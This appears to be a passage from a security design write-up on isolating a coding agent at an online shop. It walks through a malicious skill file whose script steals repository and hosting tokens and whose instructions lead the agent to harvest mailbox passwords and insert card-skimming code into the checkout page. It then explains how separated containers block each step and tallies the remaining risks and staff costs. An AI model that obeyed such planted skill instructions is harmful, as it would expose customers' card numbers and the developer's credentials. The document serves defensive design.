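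1. The developer asks for a news page. The agent reads SKILL.md and runs the skill's script, which copies the tokens for the repository and the hosting company to the attacker's server.
2. SKILL.md tells the agent to search the mailbox for messages with passwords, supposedly to find announcements. The agent puts what it finds into a hidden part of the news page.
3. The agent adds a line to the checkout page that loads code from the attacker's server, describes it as a visitor counter and deploys the website.
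4. Customers' browsers run the attacker's code, which copies the card numbers they type. The attacker also reads the passwords in the published page.
5. The developer notices and deletes the skill. The attacker still has working tokens and can put the line back.

In the divided setup, the same script finds no tokens in its container and cannot connect to the attacker's server. The log records the failed connection, which might be enough to reveal that the skill is malicious.

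A more careful attacker would leave out the script and rely on SKILL.md. The agent may follow the instruction to search the mailbox, but it has no tool for reading mail in this session. It cannot edit the checkout page either, because its container holds only the list of changes and the skill. It can put the attacker's line into the news page, but the conversion to plain text makes the line appear as visible characters, which a browser will not run and both reviewers are likely to notice. Even if they approve it, customers see a strange line of text and their card numbers stay safe.

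When the page is finished, the software deletes the container. The skill cannot leave a hook behind for later sessions, and the developer has no stolen tokens to replace.

### Remaining damage and cost

Plain text can still do harm. A malicious skill could write that the shop has a new telephone number or a new bank account for refunds, and customers might believe it. The reviewers have to check such details against what they know, because restrictions on code can't detect false statements. A template without free text would prevent this but make the skill almost useless.

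Customers can still mislead the mail session with a false report, which might make the coding agent spend an hour on a page that works, or change it for the worse. The tests also run packages by outside authors, and a malicious package could alter the code in the container before it reaches the draft branch. Both people would then have to notice the change. The agent can also write insecure code by mistake, and dividing its sessions does not prevent that.

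Staff time is the largest regular cost. Suppose the shop receives 20 conversations a day. The developer reads six that don't fit the form, at three minutes each, and approves replies to the other 14, at half a minute each. The agent also proposes four code changes, and two people each spend five minutes reviewing each change. The total is 18 + 7 + 40 = 65 minutes a day. The developer could save some of this time by letting a program send fixed answers, such as delivery times, without approval. Code reviews are harder to shorten safely, because a bad change would reach every customer.

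The agent also becomes less capable. The coding session cannot read the exact error message that a customer copied into an email unless the developer passes it on, and it cannot search the web for documentation. The developer could open a separate research session with web access and no private data, but she would have to read its results and copy over what the coding agent needs. The site-news skill can no longer fetch pictures or check whether links work, and a skill that has to combine customers' mail with private code cannot work in this setup.

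Waiting for the second reviewer may delay a small repair by hours. If the checkout page breaks in the evening and the reviewer is away until morning, the developer cannot release a repair alone. The deployment program can let her restore the last version they both approved, so the shop can keep taking orders overnight without the newest changes.
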